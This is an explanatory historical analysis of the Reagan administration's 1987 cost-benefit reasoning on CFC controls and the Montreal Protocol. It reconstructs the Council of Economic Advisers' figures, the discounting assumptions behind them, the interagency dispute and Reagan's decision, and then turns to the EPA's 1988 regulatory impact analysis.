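The deaths are from skin cancer, among people alive in 1987 and everyone born through 2075. Moore estimated that the freeze and the 20 percent cut would cost no more than $13 billion, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 100 to 1.

A blemish obscures the first digit of the $1,328 billion in surviving copies of the memo, including the one kept by CEA chairman Beryl Sprinkel. The other numbers show that the digit is a 1. A benefit of $328 billion would be only 25 times the cost, and would make a death avoided by the freeze worth a quarter as much as one avoided by the further cut.

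Moore took his figures for deaths from the EPA's risk assessment. They are much lower than those in the EPA's draft Senate testimony of the same week, in which a freeze alone would avert 1.8 million deaths. Moore did not mention the difference. At his value per death, averting 1.8 million deaths would have made a freeze worth about $2.4 trillion. Sunstein later wrote that the CEA and the EPA had both projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, but in Moore's calculation the two steps together avert about 1.07 million.

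### How the cost came to $13 billion

Moore estimated benefits into the twenty-second century, but the cost estimates available to him stopped at 2000. Industry expected a freeze to cost the United States about $1 billion in total by then. The EPA expected a 30 percent cut to cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Sprinkel's talking points for the meeting, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), estimated that a freeze on the three main CFCs would cost about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s, and a freeze plus a 30 percent cut three or four times as much.

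Moore wrote that he had taken the higher EPA estimate, and he gave a total discounted cost of at most $13 billion without showing how he got there. Since $13 billion is more than three times $4 billion, he must have extended the costs well beyond 2000, and at least two simple methods give his answer. Spreading $4 billion over thirteen years gives about $308 million a year. If the country paid that every year until 2075, the present value at a 2 percent discount rate would be $12.7 billion. If it paid $720 million a year (four times $180 million) until 2075, the present value at 5.5 percent would be $13 billion. The discount rate the CEA used therefore cannot be inferred from the cost figure.

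Moore was cautious in using the cost of a 30 percent cut as an upper limit on the cost of a 20 percent cut. But if he held annual costs flat, as both of these reconstructions do, that limit may have been too low. The EPA projected that uncontrolled CFC use would keep growing until 2050, so under a fixed cap the country would have to give up more CFCs each year. The same growth produces most of the benefits, so a consistent calculation would include it in both the costs and the benefits.

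Substitutes would limit the problem. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. But CFCs made up a very small part of the price of most products that contained them. Even if Moore's ceiling on costs was ten times too low, the benefits would still be ten times the costs.

### The value behind each death

The $1.34 million per death is a present value, so it depends on the value of a statistical life and the discount rate. Moore gave neither, and referred only to "standard assumptions". The details were probably in another memo of the same date, *Evaluating the Benefits and Costs of Stratospheric Ozone Protection*. Stephen DeCanio and Susan Woodward of the CEA wrote it for Moore. The EPA later cited their memo in its regulatory impact analysis, in an appendix on the value of reducing the risk of death.

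Federal agencies did not share a standard value of life in the 1980s. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, cites a 1982 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that gave a range of $4 million to $100 million, depending on the assumptions.

It is still possible to work out which combinations of assumptions fit Moore's result. Most of the deaths would occur in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries, so this calculation treats each as coming after 100 years. The relevant rate is the net discount rate, roughly the ordinary discount rate minus the yearly growth in the value of a life. Economists often assume that this value grows because richer people will pay more to avoid a given risk.

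| Net discount rate | Value of a life today that gives $1.34 million |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.3 million |
| 0.8% | $3 million |
| 2% | $9.7 million |
| 3% | $26 million |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

If the CEA valued a life at a few million dollars, the net rate must have been about 1 percent or less. The CEA therefore either chose a very low discount rate or assumed that the value of a life would grow at a rate just below the discount rate. The deaths would actually be spread over more than a century, which changes the exact numbers but not this conclusion.

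The two values per death in Moore's memo differ by only 0.7 percent. This is slightly more than rounding could produce, so the CEA probably did not give every death exactly the same present value. But under heavy discounting, the values would be this close only if the deaths avoided by the further cut had almost the same timing as the others.

### Why Moore called the benefit a lower bound

Moore described his benefit figure as a lower bound because it included only deaths from skin cancer. He left out nonfatal skin cancers, cataracts, and all benefits unrelated to health.

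Moore made the claim conditional on the EPA's projections and on people not changing their behaviour. The second condition matters because sun avoidance would reduce the number of cancers, as it would in the EPA's totals. Sprinkel's talking points included the reply that avoiding the sun could itself be very costly. That is true, but it doesn't justify the lower bound. Someone who covers up to avoid cancer presumably prefers doing so to running the risk, so covering up is a smaller loss to that person than the risk would be. Allowing for such choices would reduce the estimated benefit of preventing cancer deaths, though not to zero.

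According to the talking points, the CEA had also assumed no breakthrough in detecting or treating cancer. A breakthrough would reduce the benefit of CFC controls too, although the treatment might be expensive. The controls would be more valuable, however, if governments restricted carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases that were offsetting some of the ozone loss. The omitted benefits may well have outweighed the effects of sun avoidance and better medicine, but nobody had put a value on those benefits in May 1987. It was therefore reasonable to judge that the estimate was probably too low, but the CEA had not shown that it was a "lower bound."

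The background paper that went to the DPC on May 18 included only part of Moore's paragraph. It kept the numbers of deaths and the cost estimates to 2000 but omitted the phrase "lower bound", the $13 billion figure and the ratio. It replaced $1,328 billion and $106 billion with benefits "on the order of hundreds of billions". Sprinkel's talking points used the same vague phrase but restored the ratio of 100 to 1.

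### The further 30 percent cut

Moore judged the further cut by its own benefits, which is the right test for an additional step. Reporting only the combined benefit of $1,434 billion would have hidden how much less that cut added than the freeze. The freeze and the 20 percent cut account for 93 percent of the deaths avoided. Most of the projected harm came from decades of growth in CFC use, and a freeze alone would stop that growth in the countries that joined the treaty.

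Costs would also rise as cuts went deeper, because firms would begin with the cheapest changes. In a preliminary EPA analysis that the background paper summarized, firms could eliminate about 30 percent of American CFC use, weighted by its effect on ozone, in the short term for less than 15 cents a kilogram. Eliminating another 16 percent would cost $2.30 a kilogram or more.

Moore gave no cost for the further cut but judged that it "appears to be economically justified", though with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs. If it cost another $13 billion, his ceiling on the cost of the freeze and the 20 percent cut, its benefit of $106 billion would be about eight times its cost. It would be worthwhile at any cost below $106 billion. Moore also pointed out that this cut would follow a scientific, technical and economic review, by which time industry would know much more about the price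 of substitutes.

In June the Domestic Policy Council described the finding more cautiously in a memo asking Reagan to choose between options. It called the freeze and the 20 percent cut economically justified, but said further reductions were indicated "in a majority of cases". This wording suggests that the economists had tried several sets of assumptions, and that deeper cuts were not justified under some of them.

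### Counting future generations

DeCanio was a senior staff economist at the CEA in 1986–87, according to the biographical note in his *Economics of Climate Change* (1997). In his later account of the calculation, *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), he argued that officials recognized before the treaty that their economic analysis depended on ethical choices. They had to decide how to value risks to life and how much weight to give people not yet born. According to DeCanio, they adopted a principle of "intergenerational neutrality", and any reasonable comparison then overwhelmingly favoured controls.

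DeCanio was describing his own work sixteen years later, but a document from the time supports part of his account. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), talking points for a June 18 meeting with Reagan, described a responsibility to future generations both to spare them needless risks and to avoid weakening the economy they would inherit. The CEA also admitted there that it had at first been sceptical of ozone regulation.

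Neutrality between generations need not mean a discount rate of zero. Suppose that preventing a death is worth V today, that this value grows at a rate g as people become richer, and that the analyst discounts at a rate r. The present value of preventing a death t years from now is:

PV = V × ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^t

If r equals g, the two effects cancel and a death counts the same whenever it occurs.

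Whether r should equal g depends on what the discount rate is for. A formula that economists trace to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey separates the reasons for discounting:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. The pure rate of time preference, δ, reduces the weight of future welfare simply because it is in the future. Resources' *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context* explains that a positive δ implies that the welfare of future generations counts for less than our own. If δ is zero and η is 1, r equals g. An economist who treats generations equally in this sense can therefore discount money at the rate of economic growth and still count every death the same, if the value of a life grows with income. This is one way to reach the very low net rate behind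 Moore's figures.

Philosophers had already questioned discounting. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), Derek Parfit argued that a death does not matter less because it happens later. On this view, an analyst who expects future people to be richer, or thinks a forecast may be wrong, should account for this directly rather than apply a yearly discount to everything.

Economists usually reply that money spent on one form of protection could have been invested instead. If the government invested $13 billion for a century at a 5 percent real return, the fund would grow to about $1.7 trillion, or $1.7 million for each of the 992,900 deaths that the freeze and the 20 percent cut would avoid. Future Americans might prefer that fund to a protected ozone layer. At a 3 percent return, though, it would provide only about $250,000 per death.

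This argument also depends on somebody creating the fund, leaving it untouched for a century and paying it to the people harmed. The legal scholar Kysar raised that objection at a 2007 symposium on discounting, calling such compensation deeply problematic in both concept and practice. Nobody in the 1987 cabinet dispute proposed investing the money that industry would save without controls and holding it for skin cancer patients in 2087. The possible return on other investments is a good reason to look for the most effective way to help future people, but it does little to justify leaving them with the damage and no compensation.

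At the same symposium, Sunstein and Rowell argued that analysts discount only the money people would spend to reduce risks, not lives. They accepted that discounting can still produce serious unfairness between generations, but treated this as a separate problem. Viscusi, an economist who examined ozone regulation as a test case, opposed both refusing to discount and using specially low rates for future generations, because he thought either would produce inconsistent policies. It is also difficult to separate present from future generations, since many policies benefit both. Howarth (1992), in *Environmental Risks and Future Generations*, had argued that cost-benefit analysis has only a limited ability to deal with fairness between generations, and gave ozone depletion as one example.

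The choice affected the size of the CEA's ratio more than the case for the freeze and the 20 percent cut, which cost only about $13,000 per death avoided. If a life is worth $2 million and each death comes after 100 years, a net discount rate of 3 percent gives a present value of about $104,000 per death, still eight times the cost. At 7 percent the present value is $2,300, so avoided deaths alone no longer justify the cost of the controls. DeCanio's conclusion therefore requires a rate well below 7 percent, but not strict neutrality.

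The CEA counted benefits only to Americans, including those not yet born. Sunstein agreed that the low discount rate could suggest some altruism toward the future, but noted that "these were future generations of Americans". Moore's total included an American who would be born in 2075 but not a Canadian alive in 1987, although the treaty would protect both. According to Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022), counting only effects within the United States was the main reason the Trump administration's estimate of the harm from climate change was about a tenth of the Obama administration's. For CFCs, counting only Americans made the benefits smaller, but the CEA still found them to be about 100 times the American cost.

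## How far the numbers shaped the American negotiating position

The State Department adopted the American position in the ozone talks on November 28, 1986, nearly six months before Moore sent his figures to the Domestic Policy Council. It did so in a Circular 175, the document by which the department authorizes its diplomats to negotiate a treaty. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), a briefing by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, includes an excerpt from the circular. The department wanted an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging CFCs and halons, followed by scheduled cuts of as much as 95 percent. Regular scientific reviews could change the schedule or the list of chemicals.

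The department's stated reasons were precautionary. Scientists agreed that human activity was changing the chemistry of the atmosphere, but nobody knew what level of emissions was safe. The department called the risks to health significant but hard to quantify. Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, had recommended a strategy that would leave a margin of safety while research continued and push industry to develop substitutes. The department also expected the Clean Air Act and the NRDC's lawsuit to force the EPA to regulate at home, and it wanted a treaty so that American companies would not be the only ones restricted.

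The EPA's physical projections may well have influenced the position, although the excerpt puts no dollar value on the benefits. The Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* (2025), a guide to its holdings, lists a copy of the draft risk assessment dated October 1986, a month before the circular. In his draft Senate testimony of May 12, 1987, held in the Reagan Library folder, Thomas wrote that the EPA had drawn extensively on that assessment and on studies of costs when it helped develop the position. He had an interest in presenting American policy as well researched, but the dates fit his account. The CEA's $1.3 trillion estimate of benefits could not have influenced the position because it did not yet exist.

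### The dispute among the agencies

Opposition grew in early 1987, as senior officials outside the State Department and the EPA began to pay attention to the talks. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the doubters included Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from Commerce, Agriculture, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the White House staff. In a February memo, Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* writer then serving at the White House, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze and warned that the proposed 95 percent reduction would either penalize American industry or align the administration with Germany's Green Party.

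John Negroponte, the assistant secretary of state responsible for environmental affairs, reported in early May that the latest round of talks in Geneva had brought countries close to an agreement. His memo, *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (1987), came about a week before the CEA's calculation. Moore later evaluated the draft treaty from Geneva, known as the chairman's text.

Interior and OSTP, the most determined critics, questioned the science and the effect on American companies, according to Negroponte's (1987) *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*. Interior also thought the cuts unfair, because the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. It wanted Europe and Japan, which had not, to match the ban before anyone scheduled further reductions. Negroponte replied that the United States had proposed this four years earlier and failed. Other countries had pointed out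 that Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did, and that most of the long-lived CFCs already in the air came from American production.

OMB prepared the fact sheet for the council's first meeting, on May 20. A copy is in CEA chairman Beryl Sprinkel's file at the Reagan Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). OMB reported that instruments had found as much as 30 to 50 percent more ozone above 35 kilometres than the models calculated, that ground stations showed no overall trend, and that the cause of the Antarctic hole was unknown. It also noted that some studies had found no connection between melanoma and latitude. Moore's benefit estimate started from the EPA's ozone and cancer projections, so anyone who rejected those projections had no reason to accept his dollar figures.

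Supporters of the treaty had their own economic estimates before the CEA's memo. In a draft of her Senate testimony dated May 8, the EPA's Eileen Claussen estimated that a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 would cost about $200 million in total by 2000, and a 30 percent cut about $700 million. Her staff based the estimates on more than 600 ways to reduce emissions across 81 uses. A week later Moore used an EPA figure of $3 billion to $4 billion for a 30 percent cut. His figure may have been higher because it covered all the controlled chemicals, while hers covered only two. Either cost was small beside the 1.8 million deaths Claussen expected a freeze to prevent.

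The EPA also had an economic reason for wanting the further 30 percent cut on a fixed schedule. A panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists it had convened under Richard Lagow of the University of Texas concluded that the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, not technical problems, was holding back substitutes. The panel expected companies to sell the new chemicals within six years if regulation raised the price of CFCs enough. A company deciding whether to build a plant would want to know that the cut was coming. Interior and OSTP wanted to wait for better science, but waiting would weaken the incentive to develop the substitutes that would make a cut cheap.

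Defense officials objected because the armed forces used halons in fire extinguishers and CFC-113 as a solvent, and had no substitute for some of these uses. By May the agencies were inclined to freeze halons without cutting them.

The meeting of May 20 did not settle the matter. On June 1 Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the council, that a few agencies were trying to reopen the whole negotiation. He proposed that the delegation keep to the 1986 instructions, and that the matter go to Reagan if anyone had compelling objections. His letter, attached to Benedick's briefing, contains no death toll or benefit figure. Shultz wrote that industry could probably meet the 20 percent cut with existing products and processes, and that companies would have eight to twelve years to find substitutes before the 30 percent cut. His main concern was that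 if the United States retreated, it would lose credibility abroad and provoke Congress, and could end up with controls on American companies alone.

Meese (1987) answered the next day that council members had asked about the science, the health effects and a study of costs and benefits. Working groups were preparing answers for a second meeting on June 11. Benedick expected Thomas to open that meeting with the health evidence and Sprinkel to follow with the cost-benefit analysis. The council therefore gave the CEA's work a prominent place. But the talking points Benedick wrote for John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state who was to attend, did not use it. They repeated Shultz's warnings about credibility, Congress and unilateral controls. Benedick may have left the economics to Sprinkel, or he may have thought the political arguments would persuade the cabinet more.

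### Hats and sunglasses

In the best-known episode of the dispute, press reports in late May claimed that Hodel had proposed "personal protection" as an alternative to the treaty. He may never have made the remark. In Time's later account, Hodel reportedly said in a meeting that no treaty was necessary and that Americans should put on sunscreen and wear hats. Other versions added sunglasses. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* describes a Herblock cartoon that mocked the idea by also advising people to "just dig a hole" in a nuclear war.

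Negroponte's memo of May 29, with stories from the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* attached, sets out Interior's objections without mentioning hats or sunscreen. He was trying to persuade Shultz to act against Interior, so he would have had good reason to mention such a proposal if he had known it had been made. According to the index in GovInfo's *Ozone*, the Congressional Record for June 5 contains a letter from Hodel about ozone. A letter on skin cancer from Margaret Kripke, who had led the outside review of the EPA's risk assessment, appears two pages later. The Senate voted 80 to 2 that day for a resolution demanding a prompt cut of at least half.

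In January 1988 Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, repeated the story without its qualifications, stating that Hodel had argued for the policy "last July". Reagan had already decided in favour of the treaty's cuts by July 1987.

Whatever Hodel said, the argument behind the story was circulating in the government before the newspapers reported it. OMB's fact sheet of May 18 noted that changes in behaviour had tended to raise skin cancer rates and that other changes could therefore lower them. This was a legitimate criticism of the benefit estimate, and Sprinkel had prepared a reply to it for the May 20 meeting.

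The argument for personal protection was much weaker as a case against a freeze. Industry estimated the cost at about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s, or roughly 70 cents per American, less than the price of a bottle of sunscreen. Even if personal protection prevented nine-tenths of the projected deaths, the remaining benefit in Moore's calculation would be about $133 billion, ten times his upper limit for the cost of the freeze and the 20 percent cut. Hats and sunscreen would also not protect crops or marine life.

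### What Reagan decided

The council sent Reagan a memo on June 18 that set out the remaining disagreements and met with him the same day. All its members supported a freeze. Most wanted the 20 percent cut to happen automatically, though Commerce and Defense wanted to exempt CFC-113. Interior would have required a majority vote of the treaty's members first, and OSTP did not want to schedule the cut at all. The agencies disagreed most about the further 30 percent cut, on which the Domestic Policy Council recorded these positions:

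| Further 30 percent cut | Agencies in favour |
|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two-thirds of members vote to reverse it | EPA, State |
| Only if a majority of members vote for it | Health and Human Services, Justice, Energy, Defense, Council on Environmental Quality, Trade Representative |
| Not scheduled | Commerce, Interior, OSTP |

The first two options both included a scientific review before the cut, but they gave wavering members different amounts of power. If 40 percent of the members wanted the cut after the review and the rest opposed it, the cut would fail under the second option but go ahead under the first, because its opponents would fall short of the two-thirds needed to stop it.

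Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18, "Right now I don't have the answers." A handwritten note on the council's memo is dated June 24, and by then he had initialled the option backed by the EPA and the State Department on every divided question. On the further cut he overruled nine of the eleven agencies listed. The instructions in White House (1987), dated June 25, went further than the CEA's advice in some respects:

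| Step | CEA's finding in May | Reagan's instructions in June |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | Justified; with the 20% cut, benefits about 100 times costs | Seek it for CFCs and halons |
| 20% cut in CFCs | Justified, as part of the same package | Automatic, unless two-thirds of members reverse it |
| Further 30% cut | Appears justified, at a smaller ratio and after a review | Automatic after a review, unless two-thirds of members reverse it |
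| Deeper cuts | No estimate | Eventual removal of realistic threats to ozone, with no schedule |

Moore's memo supported the size of the further cut but did not settle whether it should be automatic or require a vote. His figures imply that if the automatic rule raised the chance of the cut by 10 percentage points, it would add about $10.6 billion in expected benefits, before subtracting the extra cost, though the memo does not include that calculation. The automatic rule would be a mistake only if the review was likely to show that the cut was unnecessary and members failed to cancel it. The council's memo does not list the CEA under any of the three options.

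The instructions justify the freeze on the grounds that it would secure a majority of the health and environmental benefits and encourage industry to find substitutes. They do not mention deaths or dollars. The first reason matches the economists' finding that the early steps brought most of the gain, although the EPA's projections also supported this conclusion. Nancy Risque, the cabinet secretary, told Reagan in the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987) that his choices should allow the delegation to "reaffirm strong measures" without major challenges to its past positions.

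The American position had weakened since November. The original aim was a schedule of cuts that could reach 95 percent, but the new instructions called for 50 percent. Thomas's draft testimony attributes the change to the negotiations. European governments supported a 20 percent cut, so the delegation had explored options between that and the original American proposal. The CEA evaluated the resulting compromise.

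### Did the CEA's study change the outcome?

Several participants in the dispute and people who studied it later have credited economic analysis with influencing the American position. In his 1991 book *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick called the CEA's study "a major break", according to the National Security Archive. He wrote that it dismayed the treaty's opponents and helped sway officials who had stayed out of the dispute. DeCanio, who had worked on the calculation, wrote in 2003 that economic arguments played a significant role in the administration's decision to lead the international effort. Sunstein went furthest, arguing that the United States supported strong controls because of the costs and benefits it perceived for itself.

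The State Department proposed cuts of up to 95 percent in November 1986, and even six months later Moore did not estimate the benefits of any cut beyond 50 percent. These dates contradict Sunstein's claim if he means that a formal cost-benefit analysis produced the American position. It is more plausible that informal beliefs about costs and benefits influenced it. By late 1986 the EPA believed that continued growth in CFC use would kill many Americans and that companies could reduce emissions cheaply, and officials could have acted on that belief before anyone calculated a ratio. But the State Department also gave reasons that had little to do with the number of deaths, especially the risk that the United States would impose controls and other countries would not.

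The study could still have helped to defend a position that others had created. Its effect is hard to find in the steps it supported most strongly, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 100 to 1, because most agencies had already accepted them. The draft council paper of May 15, the date of Moore's memo, recorded agreement among the agencies on a freeze and general agreement on a 20 percent cut. The agencies disagreed only about details, such as whether the cut should need a vote.

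The main dispute was over the further 30 percent cut, on which the CEA was more cautious. On June 9, more than three weeks after Moore's memo, Benedick listed the CEA as "possibly" among the agencies whose staff questioned an automatic cut. He thought Justice, the trade representative's office and possibly Defense were leaning towards the State Department and the EPA. Nine days later all three preferred a majority vote. The State Department and the EPA had not won over any other agency to the automatic cut by the time Reagan had to choose.

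The study may still have had an effect. Six agencies accepted a further cut in principle, subject to a vote, and some of them might otherwise have sided with Interior. Benedick said the study had swayed officials like theirs, but the council's papers don't show how the agencies would have voted without it.

The study probably mattered most because it left the opponents without an economic argument. Reagan had told his agencies in 1981 to regulate only when the benefits outweighed the costs, and council members had asked for that comparison. If the CEA had found that the cuts would cost more than they were worth, Interior could have presented the treaty as a violation of Reagan's own policy. Reagan would then have had to overrule his economists as well as nine agencies to approve the automatic cut. Instead, the council told him in its memo that the economic analysis broadly supported the cuts.

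The CEA was also a persuasive source for that conclusion, because nobody could easily accuse it of favouring regulation. In its talking points for the June 18 meeting, in *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the CEA compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, then explained that it came to support a strong treaty only after examining the best data available. But it did not support acting alone, and agreed with Shultz that American controls alone would hurt American companies and consumers while other countries got a free ride.

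Benedick gave Shultz the main credit for the final decision and called his personal interventions decisive in preventing a reversal of policy. He also thought that a letter from Whitehead to Howard Baker, the White House chief of staff, on the evening of June 18 had a notable effect. The National Security Archive, which published Moore's memo as evidence of the CEA's neglected influence, concludes that the analysis "must have also played a major role". This is an inference, and the Archive acknowledges that Reagan's change of mind between June 18 and June 24 remains something of a mystery. It adds that the Iran-Contra hearings had left conservatives in the administration politically weak that month. Some scholars have suggested that Reagan cared about ozone because doctors had removed skin cancers from him in 1985 and 1987.

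The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, who wrote a book on the ozone negotiations, *Transnational Environmental Policy* (2001), rejects Sunstein's explanation. He argues that an advocacy coalition prevailed despite resistance from the White House. An advocacy coalition is a group of officials, scientists, legislators, campaigners and others who share a policy goal and work for it over several years. This explains the origin of the American position better than the CEA's calculation does, because the EPA and the State Department proposed deep cuts before the economists had evaluated them. Shultz had named Benedick chief negotiator in the summer of 1986, which gave him ample time to build support, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

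But only part of the White House resisted. OSTP and some of the domestic policy staff opposed the cuts, while the CEA, also part of the president's office, supported a strong treaty. The National Security Council staff agreed that Shultz should write to Meese, and Benedick counted the vice president's office as leaning his way. Reagan then sided with the coalition. Grundmann's account is compatible with the more modest claims for the CEA, because a coalition can win partly by obtaining a favourable study from an agency that its opponents respect.

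Edward Parson gives scientific assessment a larger role in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He argues that authoritative reviews of the science, above all an international assessment published in 1986, limited how far opponents could dispute the basic risk and strengthened the case of officials who wanted strong controls. Shultz's letter supports this. He wrote that scientific certainty was probably unattainable, but that he was impressed by the growing international consensus, which was due largely to American government research. Hodel's allies kept questioning the science into June despite the assessments, but even the council's compromise memo to Reagan said that most scientists expected significant ozone loss by 2040 without global action.

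Parson's explanation also helps show how the economics depended on the science. The CEA's estimate of benefits was only as credible as the EPA's projections of ozone loss and cancer, which relied on the scientists' findings. If the 1986 assessment had found little danger from CFCs, Moore would not have had a million deaths to value.

Congress was also considering unilateral cuts of up to 95 percent, a court had set deadlines for the EPA, and the main industry group had dropped its opposition to all controls in September 1986. Any of these pressures might have kept the United States in favour of a treaty without the CEA's help. They explain less well why Reagan chose an automatic further cut over a vote, since the Senate had asked for an automatic cut but industry officially opposed any reduction beyond a freeze. The CEA's cautious support, Shultz's intervention and the Senate's resolution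 all favoured strong controls, and the documents do not show which mattered most to Reagan in making that choice.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. The EPA's estimate of 3.7 million deaths from uncontrolled CFC growth appeared in August 1988, too late to influence Reagan's instructions or the treaty. By then the agency was using its cost-benefit analysis to justify the domestic rules that would implement the treaty.

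## The regulatory impact analysis of 1987–1988

In December 1987, within three months of the Montreal Protocol's adoption, the EPA proposed a rule to carry it out. The rule would cut American CFC production to half the 1986 level by 1998 and freeze halons. EPA administrator Lee Thomas predicted that the treaty would prevent 3 million cancer deaths in the United States by 2075, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Kevin Fay, who directed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, praised the agency for staying close to the treaty. He also expected the rule to double the price of CFCs and cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010.

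Executive Order 12291 required an RIA for a rule of this size, but the EPA had rarely stated all of an RIA's costs and benefits in dollars. Clark and Miller (1987), in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, counted 15 RIAs between 1981 and 1986, and only six compared benefits and costs in money. The largest gain they credited to any of them was $6.7 billion, from stricter limits on lead in petrol. In the final ozone RIA of August 1988, the EPA estimated net benefits more than 500 times as large, though over a much longer period.

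### The value of preventing illness and death

The EPA valued each prevented death at $3 million in 1985 dollars. It assumed that this value would rise with average income until 2075, and it discounted all benefits at 2 percent a year. It also tested a value of $12 million, because Viscusi and others had proposed much higher values for risks that people do not choose to take.

Suppose that controls prevent a death in 2110. If income per person grows by 1.5 percent a year for the 90 years from 1985 to 2075 and then stops growing, the value of preventing that death will have risen to:

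$3 million × 1.015⁹⁰ ≈ $11.5 million

Discounting applies to all 125 years from 1985 to 2110. At 2 percent, the present value is:

$11.5 million / 1.02¹²⁵ ≈ $0.96 million

At 6 percent it is:

$11.5 million / 1.06¹²⁵ ≈ $8,000

Tripling the discount rate therefore makes the same death count for less than a hundredth as much.

This example is close to the average in the RIA. The EPA estimated that controls like the treaty's would prevent 3.65 million deaths, and valued preventing them at $3,440 billion, or about $940,000 each. Moore's figure at the Council of Economic Advisers had been $1.34 million per death, but the EPA's total was larger because it counted more than three times as many deaths.

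The agency gave the growth rate of the value of life as 1.7 percent a year in one chapter and about 1.5 percent in another. At 1.7 percent, the death in 2110 would have a present value of $1.15 million. The higher rate fits the results better, because the EPA's average value per death without discounting was $11.8 million, and a growth rate of 1.5 percent could not have raised it above $11.5 million.

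Nonfatal illnesses added little to the total. The EPA found no published figures for the cost of skin cancer, so in July 1987 it asked a group of specialists to estimate the cost of treatment, lost work and prevention for an average patient. Based on their answers, it used $4,000 for a basal cell cancer, $7,000 for a squamous cell cancer and $15,000 for a melanoma. These figures exclude pain, suffering and care given by relatives. The EPA valued the cancers that treaty-like controls would prevent at $74 billion.

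The EPA also used $15,000 a case for cataracts, but it valued 18.8 million prevented cases at only $3 billion. That figure must be too low. Even if all of those cases occurred in 2165, the last year the agency counted, their present value would be about $8 billion at a 2 percent discount rate. Correcting the error would make almost no difference to the total.

The agency's estimates of environmental benefits were much rougher, and it called most of them "quite speculative". It estimated the damage to soybeans from ultraviolet light, then multiplied by 3.85 to cover all the major grains. For fisheries, it relied on a study of anchovies. For rising seas, it scaled up the expected damage to the ports of Charleston and Galveston by the tonnage that passed through other ports. The agency also counted the cost of protecting plastics from sunlight and the damage to crops from ground-level ozone.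 It estimated the total benefit of avoiding these harms at $58 billion.

Prevented deaths made up 96 percent of the $3,575 billion total. The EPA put no dollar value on harm to the immune system, the effect of ground-level ozone on people's lungs, the loss of coastal wetlands, or damage to forests and most marine life.

### Costs, industry by industry

Engineers working for the EPA divided the uses of CFCs and halons into 74 applications and identified nearly 900 ways to reduce that use. Firms could switch to another product, such as fibreglass insulation instead of foam, switch to another chemical, or use less, for example by recycling refrigerant when servicing car air conditioners. The engineers rejected about 350 of these methods as too toxic, impractical or expensive and estimated costs for the rest. The final simulation included about 300 that could work together.

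For each method, the engineers estimated the year in which a firm could first use it, how long it would take to spread through the industry, and how much CFC use it could eliminate. They also estimated its cost in equipment, labour, materials, energy and research. From these figures the EPA calculated a trigger price, the rise in the price of CFCs at which the method would start to save a firm money. Small and medium-sized repair shops, for example, would recycle refrigerant only if the price rose by more than $4.49 a kilogram. Makers of car air conditioners would need a rise of $5.48 to replace CFC-12 with a new chemical, FC-134a.

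The agency ranked the methods by trigger price and assumed that firms would adopt them in that order until total use fell to the legal limit. It used the trigger price of the last method needed as its estimate of the rise in the price of CFCs. The calculation covered all CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so a cheap reduction in one industry left more CFCs for the others.

The results depended heavily on how quickly firms would act. In the EPA's slow scenario, many firms wait until prices rise and then achieve only small reductions. In its fast scenario, they start early and adopt the available methods widely. Only large repair shops recycle refrigerant in the slow scenario, which reduces CFC use in car air conditioning by 6.5 percent. If shops of all sizes recycled, the reduction would be nearly 33 percent. Electronics and metalworking firms that clean parts with CFC-113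 replace about a quarter of it with water or terpenes (solvents made from plants) in the slow scenario and half in the fast one.

The table shows the results for controls like the treaty's. The dollar totals are present values. Transfers are the extra money buyers pay for CFCs still on sale.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in CFC price per kilogram, 1989 | $6.69 | None |
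| Rise in CFC price per kilogram, 1993 | $3.93 | $1.55 |
| Rise in CFC price per kilogram, 1998 | $5.48 | $4.49 |
| Real costs to 2000 | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Real costs to 2075 | $39.5 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Transfers to 2000 | $7.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Transfers to 2075 | $13.6 billion | $6.9 billion |

In the fast scenario, the price of CFCs does not rise until 1993, because firms can meet the freeze with methods that cost nothing or save money. In the slow scenario, CFCs cost more than four times as much in the first year.

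A few industries account for much of the difference. If solvent users alone acted quickly, the 1989 price rise would fall from $6.69 to $1.95 a kilogram. Quick action by five industries (solvents, hospital sterilization, aerosols, and the makers and repairers of car air conditioners) would halve the real costs up to the year 2000, even if all the others remained slow.

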